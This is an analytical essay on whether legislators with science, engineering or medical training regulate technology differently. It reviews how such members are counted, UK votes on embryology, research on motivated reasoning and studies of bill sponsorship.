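# Do Legislators with Technical Backgrounds Regulate Emerging Technology Differently?

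## What a technical background is and why it might matter in a legislature

Legislators have a technical background if they hold a degree in science, engineering, computing or mathematics (the STEM fields), or have worked in one of those fields. Such legislators are scarce. The most common professions in the US Congress are law, business and politics, and social scientists have long outnumbered scientists in the British House of Commons. Legislators in both have to write the law on gene editing, encryption, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI), often while the technology is still changing and experts still disagree about its effects. Campaign groups, engineers and some academics therefore argue that parties should recruit, and voters elect, more people who understand the technology.

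It is less obvious whether that would change the law, let alone improve it. A scientist in a legislature also belongs to a party, has probably worked for someone with a stake in the law, and, unlike most scientists, wanted to be a politician. If she legislates differently from her colleagues, the cause could be her training or any of these other factors.

### Whom to count

Anyone counting technically trained legislators has to decide whether a degree is enough or only a job will do, how advanced the degree must be, whether medicine belongs, and whether running a technology company is equivalent to doing research. The decisions matter a great deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists the occupations that members declared at the start of the 2025–2026 Congress, which has 541 members including non-voting delegates. Widening the rule step by step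 gives these totals, on the assumption that no member appears under two headings:

| Occupations included | Members | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, chemists and a geologist | 5 | 0.9% |
| The same, plus engineers | 15 | 2.8% |
| The same, plus software company executives | 20 | 3.7% |
| The same, plus physicians, dentists, nurses, pharmacists and an optometrist | 51 | 9.4% |

The widest count of members with technical backgrounds is ten times the narrowest. Counts differ even within a single field. In medicine, 20 members have worked as physicians, while 26 hold medical degrees. The Congressional Research Service counts ten engineers, while *Blueprint for Success in Congress* (Keeney, 2025), an article in an engineering industry magazine, counts nine.

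The strictest common definition of a technical background is a doctorate in science. The Scientist's *US Scientists Running for Office in Record Numbers*, written before the 2018 elections, found only one member of Congress who met it, the physicist Bill Foster. That count is correct only if mathematics is not considered a science, because Jerry McNerney of California, then a House member, had a doctorate in mathematics.

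State legislatures offer a much larger group. The Eagleton Institute of Politics at Rutgers University keeps a national database of state legislators trained in science, engineering or health care, and its *Scientists in State Politics* (2023) gives the criteria for inclusion. Scientists and engineers need a master's degree or a doctorate. Health professionals need a professional degree in medicine, dentistry, pharmacy or a related field, though nurses need only a bachelor's. The rule therefore includes a newly graduated nurse but excludes someone with a bachelor's degree in computer science and twenty years of experience writing software. The coding of individual legislators is looser than the rule. The scientists include legislators with a master's in agriculture education or a doctorate in economic geography, and one of the engineers has a master's in chemistry. Psychologists with a PhD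 are listed as scientists, but one with a PsyD, the practitioner's doctorate, is listed as a health professional.

The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *2025 by the Numbers* (2025) gives inconsistent figures for the decline in such legislators. It reports that the database held 309 of them in September 2024 and 231 in March 2025, out of 7,523 state legislators, and calls this fall of a quarter in about six months a warning flag. But it also reports that health professionals fell from 211 to 193, scientists from 74 to 72 and engineers from 26 to 22. None of these groups shrank by more than 15.4%, so the total cannot have fallen by 25%, and the three figures for 2025 add up to 287, not 231.

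The same article breaks the 2025 total down by sex and counts 65 men and 72 women as health professionals. Their sum, 137, fits a total of 231. The figure of 193 matches a list of health occupations that includes 57 "other" professionals, such as public health and mental health specialists. Without those 57, the list comes to 136. Most likely, one tally included the "other" professionals and the other tally did not, in which case the real decline was nearer 7%. Health professionals are the majority by either count. The 22 engineers make up about one in 340 state legislators.

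Older Rutgers figures also require caution. Rutgers' *National inventory of scientists, engineers and health care professionals*, an earlier release, listed 197 health professionals, 20 scientists and 11 engineers. By February 2023 the figures were 220, 74 and 22. The number of scientists in state politics nearly quadrupled while the number of health professionals grew by about an eighth. A change in the counting seems a much more likely explanation than real growth, so the series is a poor guide to trends.

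### Few compared with whom?

In Britain, 93 of the 541 graduates in the 2015–2017 House of Commons (17%) held STEM degrees, according to a University of Bath summary of research by Hilde Coffé and Joshua Myers. The summary compares this with the 46% of UK students who graduated in STEM subjects in 2019. It also gives a total of 103 for the House elected in 2019, but that total counts MPs with STEM "backgrounds or interests", so it does not show that the number with STEM degrees rose.

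The comparison with students somewhat overstates the shortfall, because most MPs left university decades before 2019 and the mix of subjects has changed since. A comparison with all living graduates is fairer. For the United States, Newsroom America's *Census Bureau* (2026) reports an official estimate that 41.6 million people aged 25 and over held a degree in STEM "or a related field" in 2025, about 47% of everyone with at least a bachelor's degree. Nearly all members of Congress are graduates, but even the widest count in the table above is far below 47%. That count is based on occupations, however, and would rise if it included members who studied a science but never practised it.

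The picture can reverse when legislators are compared with the whole population. Keeney notes that engineers make up 0.5% of Americans and 1.7% of Congress. A definition based on skills used at work would also include the many STEM workers without a bachelor's degree, who hardly appear in legislatures. The Association of American Universities (AAU), drawing on a National Science Board report, puts the American STEM workforce at 37 million people in 2024, counting everyone who mainly uses STEM skills on the job. Of these, 49% have no bachelor's degree.

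### Three hard cases

Physicians have years of scientific training and read clinical evidence as part of their work. That background is close to ideal for considering a law on vaccines, but it may help little more than any other demanding education with a law on encryption. Physicians and other health professionals outnumber scientists and engineers combined in American state legislatures. A study that includes them therefore mostly measures what legislators with medical backgrounds do, and its results may not carry over to computing.

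A patent lawyer with a physics degree has a technical background if the test is her education, but not if it is her occupation. Under the Rutgers rule, she qualifies only if she has a master's rather than just a bachelor's. Her work isn't research, but reading technical documents and arguing about them every day may prepare her better for drafting technology law than a laboratory career would. Similar disputes have come up over real members. After the 2018 elections, a popular science website published a list of new "scientists" in Congress, and the biologist Jerry Coyne reviewed each name in a blog post, *Eighteen new scientists elected to Congress* (2018). He struck off Joe Cunningham, an engineer who had become a lawyer, and Kevin Hern, who had an engineering degree and had worked in aerospace and programming before making his career with McDonald's.

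The third case is a software founder who never studied computing. He clearly has a technical background by occupation, though not by degree, if he wrote the software rather than only raising money for it. The Congressional Research Service lists five software company executives but does not record whether they wrote software. Unlike a physics graduate, a founder also has a personal and perhaps financial tie to the industry that the law would govern.

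No single definition of a technical background suits every purpose. For the regulation of computing, the definition closest to what the advocates have in mind excludes medicine and includes anyone with either a relevant degree or hands-on work experience, but few published counts use it.

### Who runs, and for which party

*Political Scientists* (2020), by the political scientist Matthew Motta, is the best profile of technically trained candidates. It covers almost 200 people with STEM backgrounds who ran in the 2018 congressional elections. (A HuffPost tally for the same elections, cited by The Scientist, had a little over 60.) Three quarters of Motta's candidates were running for Congress for the first time. Most were Democrats, and most were men. Among the Democrats, women were at least as likely as men to reach the general election. Sitting members did better than newcomers, as they nearly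 always do, and candidates endorsed by the political group 314 Action did better than those who weren't. Motta's study is descriptive, so it doesn't show whether the endorsement helped or the group picked likely winners.

314 Action has grown since. In *MEMO*, a press release from the group, Giagnorio (2026) describes it as the only organisation that recruits, trains and elects "Democratic scientists", and reports more than 500 endorsements and $22 million of spending for the 2026 elections. The group takes a broad view of who counts as a STEM candidate. The six House candidates featured in the memo include two physicians, an "engineer-by-training" who is now a law professor, and a former state representative labelled a "first responder".

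Fourteen of the group's 17 House candidates won in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *The Blue Tsunami Swept Doctors and Scientists Into Office* (2026), which quotes Wired. Haupt (2026), in *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms*, mentions a paediatrician, a microbiologist and a mathematician among the Democratic winners. WNYC's *The Democratic 'STEM' Wave Sends Record Number of Healthcare Professionals and Scientists* reports a record but doesn't give the number. A count comparable with the table above won't be available until the new Congress meets in January 2027.

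The names so far suggest that medicine will again dominate. *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (Kim, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting, lists six winners. Three are physicians, including the neurosurgeon John Cowan, the only Republican of the six. Rebecca Bennett has a degree in chemical engineering, but the 314 Action memo presents her as a former Navy test pilot and health care leader. The other two taught at universities, Daniel Biss in mathematics and Jasmine Clark in biology.

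The Democratic tilt is recent and varies by profession. Simmons-Duffin (2026) points out in *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress* that most physicians who have served in Congress were Republicans. The Eagleton Institute of Politics found that in the state legislatures of 2023, most health professionals and most engineers were Republicans, while most scientists were Democrats. Choosing whom to count as "technical" therefore also determines which party the group leans towards.

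### How a bill becomes law, and where one member counts

In the US Congress, any member can introduce a bill, usually after staff and the chamber's drafting lawyers have turned an idea into legal text. The bill goes to a committee that specialises in the subject. The committee can hold hearings to question witnesses, then amend the text and vote on whether to send it further. Most bills stop here because the committee never takes them up. If the committee advances a bill and the leadership finds time for it, the whole chamber debates it and votes. The other chamber must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Government agencies often fill in the technical detail afterwards.

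The British procedure has similar steps, but ministers introduce most of the bills that become law, and their departments prepare the text. MPs debate a bill's principle, a committee examines it clause by clause, and both Houses must agree on the wording. An MP who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, but few of these pass.

A single member has the most influence early in the legislative process. During agenda-setting, when a legislature chooses which problems and bills to consider, a determined member can raise a subject that nobody else had thought of. In committee, where perhaps a few dozen people work on a bill, a good question to a witness or a well-chosen amendment can change what the law requires. In the final vote, she is one of 435 members in the House of Representatives or 650 in the Commons, and her party has usually told her how to vote, except in free votes,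 when parties give no instruction.

Research has tended to focus on votes rather than drafting. A roll-call vote (in Britain, a division) leaves a public record of every member's choice, which makes votes easy to study, as Goodwin's work on scientists in the UK Parliament illustrates. A quiet correction to a definition in a draft bill leaves hardly any trace. Technical training may therefore have shaped a bill even if trained and untrained members vote the same way on it.

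### Five ways in which training could matter

The most obvious reason a technical background might matter is knowledge. A member who has worked with databases may notice that a bill requires deleting records that the system cannot isolate. Such knowledge is specific to a field and goes out of date. If it is what matters, a nuclear physicist should do better on reactor safety than on social media, and someone who left the field thirty years ago should do worse than someone who left last year. The effect should appear in the wording of bills and in committee questions, but not necessarily in votes, because two engineers can agree on what a system does and disagree on whether to ban it.

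A technical background may also teach habits of reasoning that apply outside a legislator's own field. Ron Estes, a Republican engineer in the House, told Keeney that engineering teaches "logical problem-solving using facts". If so, members with technical training should differ from their colleagues on every subject, and those from different parties should move closer together when the evidence is strong. Lawyers and accountants would say much the same of their own training, so it matters which colleagues the technically trained members are compared with.

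A technical background might also matter because it often comes with an interest in technology. Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat who worked as an industrial engineer, told Keeney that more engineers in Congress might spot issues such as AI and biotechnology sooner. We would expect interested legislators to produce more bills and questions about technology, but not necessarily better or worse ones. Their interest may not come from their training, since people often study engineering because they already care about machines.

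A former researcher with professional ties to their field can call someone who knows the answer to a technical question, but may also have absorbed that person's view of what the government should do. If these ties influence legislators, a recent career should matter more than an old degree, and members should lean towards the interests of their former field. Scientists, for example, should tend to support research budgets, and software executives should tend to support light rules for software.

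A technical background may give a legislator credibility with her colleagues. Those who cannot judge a technical claim may follow a member who seems able to, a possibility that researchers have examined by experiment. The effect would then appear in the behaviour of untrained members, who would co-sponsor her bills and adopt her amendments. Because it would depend on her reputation, a surgeon might sway colleagues on machine learning without knowing anything about it. A legislature would also need only a few such members, perhaps one trusted person in each party.

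These predictions matter for how a study defines a technical background. Classifying members by degree is suited to detecting the effects of knowledge and habits of reasoning, but not those of ties, which come from jobs.

### Selection effects and party

A selection effect here is a difference caused by who enters politics rather than by their training. Party is the most obvious source. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a privacy bill, whatever they studied. If three in four technically trained members are Democrats, 70% of the trained members will support it. If the untrained members are evenly divided between the parties, 60% of them will. The ten-point gap is due entirely to party. If enough physicians then joined the technical group, in a period when most of them were Republicans, to make it three quarters Republican, its support would drop to 50% and the apparent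 effect of training would change sign.

Comparing members only with others in their own party removes this error but can introduce a smaller one. If studying climate science draws some people towards one party, then part of the effect of training comes through party choice, and a comparison within parties leaves that part out.

Other kinds of selection remain even within a party. Foster said before the 2018 elections that attacks on science had put "all scientists on edge", and some candidates that year gave the same reason for running. People who enter politics to defend science will probably legislate differently from scientists who stayed in the laboratory, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a randomly chosen chemist would legislate. Recruiters also select candidates who share their aims, and voters choose among those who run. Makse assembled data on the occupations of state legislators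 in 98 chambers between 1993 and 2012, and used them partly to analyse how a district's population and politics affect its chance of electing someone from a given profession. A district full of technology workers may elect an engineer, but it would want much the same laws from a lawyer. The ideal evidence would come from places that are alike except that one happened to elect a trained candidate, and very close elections come nearest to this.

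### The case for electing more of them, in five premises

The argument for electing more technically trained lawmakers is usually made in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs all of the following:

1. Laws about technology turn on technical facts.
2. Technically trained members judge those facts better than other members do.
3. They act on that judgement when they draft, amend and vote.
4. Loyalty to the industry or profession they came from does not cancel the gain.
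5. Staff and advisers could not supply the same knowledge to members without the training.

Each premise looks reasonable on its own, but if each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

Some technology laws depend more on technical facts than others. Engineers are the right people to judge whether a messaging company can give the police access to encrypted messages without weakening security for everyone else. But how much privacy to give up for how much safety is a question of values, and a doctorate gives a legislator no special authority to answer it. Many bills involve both kinds of question, and legislators may present disagreements about values as disagreements about facts.

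The claim that technical training improves a legislator's judgement depends on how well the training matches the subject of the law. Most technically trained legislators in the United States come from health care, so advocates of the claim must either show that medical training helps with subjects such as algorithms or admit that the relevant group is tiny. Even a member who sees that a provision cannot work may vote for it because the party wants it. Loyalty to a former industry is most worrying in members who recently left a technology company, who also have the most current expertise.

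The premise about staff and advisers may be the weakest, and people who want more scientists in office discuss it least. Members already rely on other people for most of what they know about tax, defence and farming. A legislature can hire a cryptographer in a few weeks, while recruiting one as a candidate takes years, and the candidate may then lose. To justify that effort, an elected expert has to do something an adviser cannot, either by recognising a problem that nobody thought to ask an adviser about or by persuading colleagues who would ignore a memo.

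## Votes by scientists and engineers in parliament

The most direct test of whether scientists vote differently from other legislators comes from the British House of Commons. In *Political Science?* (2015), the political scientist Mark Goodwin compared how MPs with and without a scientific background voted in 20 House of Commons votes on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. After allowing for party, he found no clear difference between the two groups.

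### The embryology votes of 2008

Since 1990 Britain had regulated fertility treatment and embryo research through a licensing authority, and by the mid-2000s the science had advanced. White (2008), in *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill [HL]*, explained to MPs that the new bill covered both the use of embryos in research and the legal definition of parenthood. Much of the argument was about "admixed" embryos, which combine human and animal material and which researchers wanted as a source of stem cells. MPs also disagreed about "saviour siblings", babies conceived after embryo testing so that their cord blood can treat a sick brother or sister, and about whether fertility treatment should require a father. Some used the bill to reopen debate on the time limit for abortion.

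In *Do we need more scientists in Parliament?*, a summary for general readers, Goodwin counted MPs as having a scientific background if they had worked in a scientific, technical or medical occupation, or held at least a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, including medicine. Of the 649 MPs who could have voted at least once, 54 (8%) met this definition.

Goodwin's count looks low. By the 2015–2017 Parliament, 93 MPs held STEM degrees, a figure that excludes those who qualified only by occupation. Either the number rose quickly or Goodwin's sources missed some people. Such an error would matter little, because even if the comparison group of 595 included 40 unrecognised scientists, they would shrink any true gap between the groups by only about 7%.

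Scientist MPs were no more likely than other MPs to resist restrictions on research or clinical practice. Goodwin also did not find that they voted more often or were more likely to take a minority position within their own party. The results were the same in free votes.

### A good test of one thing

On an ordinary bill, whips enforce each party's line, so MPs' training can have little effect on how they vote. On the embryology bill, however, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs had free votes, even on the bill as a whole. The Labour government first planned to whip its MPs throughout, but the prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave way under pressure from Catholics. He allowed free votes on three controversial measures, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity. Science in Parliament's *Whitsun 2008* (2008) had listed the expected topics as admixed embryos,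 saviour siblings and the need for a father, with further free votes on abortion.

The subject also made finding an effect more likely. The law would determine which experiments were legal, so researchers had a clear interest in the outcome, and Goodwin's definition included physicians, whose training was closest to the subject.

Some of Goodwin's readers still thought he had picked the wrong law. One commented that the real worry was whether politicians understand scientific method when they use evidence, which this Act did little to test. The objection has merit because the main disputes were about values, such as whether creating an admixed embryo is wrong or whether a child needs a father, and embryology cannot settle them. An engineer or a physicist also probably knew no more about embryos than a lawyer.

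The votes were therefore a fairly good test of whether scientists in parliament support the interests of science, but were poorly suited to showing whether they judge technical facts better than other members. A free vote on a clause that specialists of all parties thought unworkable would test technical judgement more closely, but such votes are rare.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed?

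A finding of no difference is only informative if the study would have noticed one. Suppose that the House divides evenly and everyone votes. The standard error of the gap between 54 scientists and 595 others, in a single division, is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 54 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 595) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. All the MPs are in the data, so this is not sampling error in a pollster's sense. It measures how far apart the groups would typically be by luck if training had nothing to do with votes.

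By the usual 5% standard, an observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 14 points, to be statistically significant. A true gap of exactly 14 points would pass that test only about half the time. For the test to detect a gap four times out of five, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 20 points. For example, if 50% of other MPs supported a clause, about 70% of the scientists would have to support it.

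Absences increase the gap needed. TheyWorkForYou's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill* (2008) records 217 votes in favour of requiring a father and a mother and 292 against, with 132 MPs absent. If scientists attended at the same rate as other MPs, about 43 of them voted, and the gap needed rises to about 22 points.

Pooling 20 divisions helps, but by less than one might think. If each vote were independent of the rest, the standard error would shrink by the square root of 20, to 1.6 points. But these are the same 649 people voting on related questions, and an MP who opposes one kind of embryo research will probably oppose another. The more consistent MPs are, the less each extra division adds:

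| Correlation between an MP's votes in different divisions | Standard error of the pooled gap (points) | Gap found four times in five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 1 (always on the same side) | 7.1 | 20 |

Pooling also averages the effect of training across questions. If training moved votes by 20 points in the five divisions closest to laboratory research and not at all in the other 15, the average effect would be only 5 points.

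Controlling for party removes its selection effect and also makes the estimate more precise, because party explains much of the variation between MPs. If each party splits 80 to 20, in opposite directions, the standard error for a single division falls from 7.1 points to 5.7, and the gap needed for reliable detection falls from 20 to 16. With these adjustments combined, Goodwin could probably have reliably detected an average gap of about 10 points. His results make a large effect unlikely but are compatible with a modest one, so his article reports only "no strong evidence" of a difference.

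A 10-point difference among 54 MPs changes five or six votes, which moves the majority by about 11. Goodwin and Bates (2015), in *The 'Powerless Parliament'?*, a longer account of the same Act, report that the Commons defeated 17 substantive amendments in committee, each by at least 63 votes. Even if half the House had been scientists, a 10-point effect would have shifted the majority by only about 54. On this bill, then, any effect too small for Goodwin to detect was also too small to change the law through votes alone.

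His finding on dissent is weaker, because there were so few rebels. Sixteen Labour MPs defied the whip to oppose the bill in October 2008, according to PinkNews' *Ruth Kelly among Labour fertility bill rebels* (2008). If scientists were as common in the Labour Party as in the House, we would expect only one or two of those rebels to be scientists, too few to show whether scientists rebelled even twice as often as their colleagues.

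### Little to set beside it

There seems to be no equivalent study of votes on climate, energy, research or technology in the US Congress or any other national parliament. Motta writes in *Political Scientists* that few researchers have studied even the scientists and engineers who run for office as a group.

One likely reason is that the current Congress has only about 15 scientists and engineers. By the calculation above, a researcher looking at a single evenly split vote could reliably detect only a gap of about 37 points or more. Detecting a smaller gap would mean pooling many votes over many years, as researchers have done for religion. Between 1973 and 2009, House members from different religious traditions voted differently on environmental bills, although party and constituency explained a growing share of the difference.

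Party affiliation is the other obstacle. Democrats made up 73% of the candidates Motta studied, according to a PoliSciData summary. If elected members had the same balance and the rest of Congress were evenly divided, a strict party-line vote would produce a 23-point gap between the two groups from party alone. Congress also has no real equivalent of the British free vote, in which parties do not tell members how to vote.

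Emmeline Ledgerwood, who studied archived interviews with 35 former British MPs, also found little research on whether a scientific background affects what MPs do. Twenty-six of the 35 mentioned some technical, medical or scientific education or work, but the most active on scientific subjects had no formal training in science. Tam Dalyell, who wrote a *New Scientist* column for more than 40 years, had switched from mathematics to history at university. This is suggestive, but the way Ledgerwood chose interviews biases the comparison. She searched interview summaries for scientific or related parliamentary activities, so an MP with an engineering background could be included for mentioning an old job, while one without a technical background would usually have had to work on science in Parliament.

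By contrast, *Does Experience matter?* (Ting, 2016), a doctoral thesis on British MPs first elected in 2010, found that earlier careers influenced how they voted. Ting looked at occupations in general, so the result doesn't contradict Goodwin's, but it makes it harder to argue that an MP's past has no effect on their votes.

### Party and constituents

Even in free votes, without whips, most Labour MPs usually vote one way and most Conservatives the other, according to an analysis from Queen Mary University of London. The 2008 votes seem to have followed this pattern. *Divisions in the Conservative Party on Conscience Issues* (Marsh, 2011) discusses research on those votes, which concluded that conscience issues were still mainly party issues.

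MPs in the same party may vote alike on embryos because they share the same views. Raymond and Worth, in *Explaining voting behaviour on free votes*, consider another explanation, that MPs identify with their party much as loyal voters do and this attachment shapes their votes. In either case, a scientist would vote like her party colleagues without being told to.

MPs also heard from the public, and those with doctorates in biology would have had the same kinds of letters to answer as their colleagues. Nick Herbert, a Conservative, wrote in *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill* that he had received a great deal of mail, most of it worried about the bill. He sided with the many constituents who wanted a lower time limit for abortion, but supported some kinds of hybrid embryo because they might lead to treatments.

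### Does training protect against partisan reasoning?

Psychologists have found that people often look for, weigh and remember evidence in ways that protect what they already believe, which is called motivated reasoning. Someone trained to find flaws in studies may be particularly good at finding them in studies she dislikes. This may weaken the case for electing scientists, which assumes that people who understand evidence follow it.

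Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for this pattern in the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large US national survey. They tested whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people with more general education, more science education or higher scores on a science quiz, on each of six subjects: stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution, climate change, nanotechnology and genetically modified food.

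On the first four subjects, the political gap was wider among people with more education by at least one of these measures. Political views were measured on a seven-point scale, and each step towards conservatism lowered the odds of accepting evolution, for example. Among people with more science education, each step lowered the odds by roughly a further quarter. Over the whole scale, this is a fivefold difference in odds beyond the gap among people with less science education. On stem cell research, the subject closest to the British votes, the gap was wider among people with more education by all three measures.

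Nanotechnology and genetically modified food showed no such pattern. Both were controversial, but Americans had not yet divided over them along party lines. This suggests that training is most likely to influence legislators on an emerging technology before the parties take sides, which they have often done by the time a bill reaches a recorded vote.

These results apply only loosely to scientists in office. Respondents counted as having "high" science education if they had taken a school science class and one college science course, which is far short of a technical background. The climate analysis included only 141 people. The survey also cannot show that education caused the wider gaps. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be better at defending a position, more confident than their knowledge warrants, or better informed about what their side believes. By contrast, respondents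 who trusted scientists more were also more accepting of scientific findings, about equally among liberals and conservatives.

Politicians might be more careful with evidence than the public, since they handle it for a living. Researchers tested this in November 2014 by emailing all 2,445 Danish city councillors, of whom 954 took part. The councillors first answered questions about whether public bodies or private firms should provide public services. They then saw invented figures on user satisfaction with two suppliers and had to identify the better one. The figures were raw counts, which the councillors had to convert into proportions. One supplier satisfied 84% of its users and the other 75%, so there was only one right answer.

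When the suppliers were called A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their ideology made no significant difference. Other councillors saw the same figures with the suppliers labelled public and private. Among them, those whose views best fitted the result were right 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 38% to 61% for those whose views fitted it worst, which in some versions of the test is worse than guessing. Ideology had a statistically significant effect in three of the four comparisons, which covered schools and road maintenance.

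Giving the councillors more evidence did not reduce their bias. In a further experiment, on rehabilitation after injuries, they saw one, three or five sets of figures that all showed the same provider doing better. When the private provider was better, the gap between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one set to 50 points with five. The gap grew about as much when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias, so holding office did not evidently protect against it.

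The experiments compared councillors by ideology, not training, so they don't show whether an engineer would have been swayed in the same way. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* comes closer to that question, with experiments on 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. Most treated unreliable evidence as informative, and statistical literacy did not necessarily change what persuaded them. When a policy's reported effect was large, they found good and bad studies equally convincing.

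Motivated reasoning among scientist MPs could also be strong without showing up in Goodwin's averages. Scientists in one party might be keener on embryo research than their colleagues, and scientists in another more hostile, so the differences would cancel out. His test for dissent would detect some of this, because such MPs would rebel less often, but it could not detect much with 54 people spread over several parties.

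### What the scientists did before the votes

Goodwin doubts that his result shows scientists are useless in Parliament. He argues that scientist MPs had already done their work in committee, months or years before anyone voted. He and Stephen Bates examined that earlier period using committee reports, debates and 28 interviews, 26 of them with current or former parliamentarians.

In 2005 the Commons Science and Technology Committee published a review of the 1990 law that became the basis for much of the new Act. Four of the committee's 11 members had science doctorates and two more were medical doctors. Of the 18 MPs who took part in its three inquiries on the subject, 12 (67%) had a scientific background, compared with 8% of the whole House.

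Their influence is clearest in the rule on admixed embryos. In 2006 the government proposed what amounted to a ban on creating them for research. The Science and Technology Committee argued for allowing them, as did a joint committee of MPs and peers whose 18 members included four former research scientists. The government changed its mind, and the Act permitted the research. The joint committee also persuaded ministers to drop a plan to merge the fertility regulator with another agency.

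Goodwin and Bates found that most MPs without specialist knowledge were then content to trust the committees. Members who were scientists encouraged this trust through cross-party briefings and conversations in the Westminster tea rooms. One opponent of the bill admitted that "the more erudite people" on the science committee supported it.

This kind of deference could produce Goodwin's null result even if training affects how MPs vote. Suppose that 80% of scientist MPs favour a clause, but only 60% of other MPs would favour it without the scientists' influence. If the scientists persuade enough colleagues to raise support among the others to 80%, the gap disappears, and a study of votes would find no effect of training.

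There is good evidence from the United States that legislators follow colleagues who know more about a subject. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong (2020) studied cases between 1979 and 2015 in which a member joined a committee partway through a session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved, and then learned about the committee's subject. Colleagues who had often co-sponsored the member's bills began to vote with the member more often on bills from the new committee, compared with similar pairs of legislators. Fong estimates that following expert colleagues accounts for 5.4% to 31.5% of voting decisions in Congress, and finds that legislators also follow experts from the other party.

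Evan Harris, a physician on the science committee, led for the Liberal Democrats on embryo research in 2008, but the party's MPs did not always defer to him. According to the party supporters' website Lib Dem Voice, only 28 of them, or 44%, voted his way on all three questions about hybrid embryos, and 15 voted against him on all three. MPs are probably most likely to follow an expert colleague when they have no firm view of their own.

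It is also uncertain whether scientific training gave the committees their influence. Many of the interviewees were describing the importance of their own work, although the government's reversal on admixed embryos is documented. The proposed ban had followed the Chief Medical Officer's advice, so experts were divided. Five of the 11 members of the 2005 committee rejected its report and wrote their own, asking for a broader treatment of the issues. The objections to merging the regulators were largely about whether it would save money, a question that requires no knowledge of biology. The committees also had the advantage of starting before ministers had settled their position.

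The legislators Fong studied also gained their influence by serving on a committee, not from a degree they held before entering Congress. A lawyer who spent a year or two on a science committee might gain much of the same influence.

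## The subjects they raise and the quality of their bills

A technical background could change the subjects a legislator raises without helping her bills advance, and it could help them advance without making them better. Arguments for electing more scientists tend to treat these three effects as one benefit. A legislator who introduces five bills on facial recognition and gets two passed has put the subject in front of her colleagues and shown that she can get bills passed, but the laws may still be poor. Their definitions may miss the cameras she was worried about, or the police may have no practical way to comply. Researchers have studied the subjects legislators raise and the progress of their bills in some detail, but hardly anyone has studied the bills' quality.

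### Which subjects members raise

Parties tell members how to vote far more often than they tell them which problems to prioritize. Lawmakers have a great deal of discretion over their priorities, and their backgrounds influence the proposals they make, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Government Priorities are Shaped by the Professional Background of Legislators*. New members of the US Congress, for example, introduce and co-sponsor more bills on subjects related to their earlier careers. In one Latin American legislature, members from different social classes sponsored very different bills even though the parties controlled how they voted. Any effect of technical training is therefore more likely to appear in legislators' bills than in the votes in which Goodwin found no clear difference.

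Myers and Coffé (2021), in *The impact of a STEM background on MPs' legislative behaviour*, examined private members' bills in the British Parliament of 2015–2017. They recorded whether each MP had studied a STEM subject, worked in a STEM occupation, or done both, and they counted health care as STEM. They then measured whether each MP had proposed at least one STEM bill, and what share of the MP's proposed bills were about STEM. They counted both presenting and co-sponsoring a bill as proposing it.

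A STEM background had no significant effect on whether an MP proposed at least one STEM bill. It did affect the share of an MP's proposals that were STEM bills, but only for MPs who had both studied and worked in STEM. STEM bills made up 35% of their proposals, compared with 25% for other MPs, after allowing for party, age, sex, experience, ministerial roles, number of bills proposed and type of constituency.

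That difference is modest and could be due to chance. Three kinds of background and two outcomes make six comparisons. If background made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look statistically significant about 26% of the time. The link also varied with how educated an MP's constituents were, so part of it may reflect what voters wanted.

Myers and Coffé write in their summary for general readers, *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM*, that the effect holds for co-sponsors but not for presenters. The journal abstract says only that it is stronger for co-sponsors. There may have been too few presenters to show an effect. A private member's bill has one presenter but can have up to 11 other supporters. MPs proposed only 58 STEM bills in that Parliament, so there were at most 58 presenters but up to 638 places for co-sponsors.

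Myers and Coffé suggest that MPs without a STEM background recruit colleagues who have one to make a bill look better informed. If so, the untrained MP chose the subject and the trained one added her name. Trained MPs may also seek out STEM bills to support, in which case their background did shape their priorities. The names on a bill don't show who approached whom.

Women with STEM degrees proposed more STEM bills than other women, while men with STEM degrees proposed fewer than other men. Women with STEM degrees had a 72% chance of proposing at least one STEM bill, compared with 30% for men with STEM degrees. STEM bills made up 39% of these women's proposals and 12% of these men's.

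One possible reason is that women have to overcome more barriers to study these subjects, so those who do may care about them more. Another is that 38 of the 58 STEM bills concerned the life sciences, mostly health care, and 13% of women MPs had worked in that field, compared with 3% of men. This explains the women's high figures better than it explains the men's low ones. A male engineer has no special reason to propose a health bill, but he should be no less likely to propose one than a male historian.

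The sample is also small. About 190 women sat in that House, so the 11% who had studied life sciences were about 20 people. Even if 30 women had a STEM degree of any kind, a figure of 72% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The gap between women and men is too wide to be due to chance alone, but its true size is quite uncertain.

For technology law, the large share of health bills is a bigger problem than the small numbers. Without the life sciences, only 20 bills remain for all other STEM subjects combined, or about ten a year. Myers and Coffé conclude that electing more MPs with STEM backgrounds may improve policy, but their results show at most that such MPs support more bills on STEM subjects, mainly health.

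The best reason to expect more from technically trained members on a new technology comes from research on criminal justice policy. Makse (2021), in *Expertise and the Championing of Policy Innovations in State Legislatures*, studied who wrote and co-sponsored bills on 14 such policies in the American states between 1993 and 2004. A relevant professional background and a seat on a relevant committee both strongly predicted who championed a policy. Both mattered less as more states adopted the policy and ordinary members took it up.

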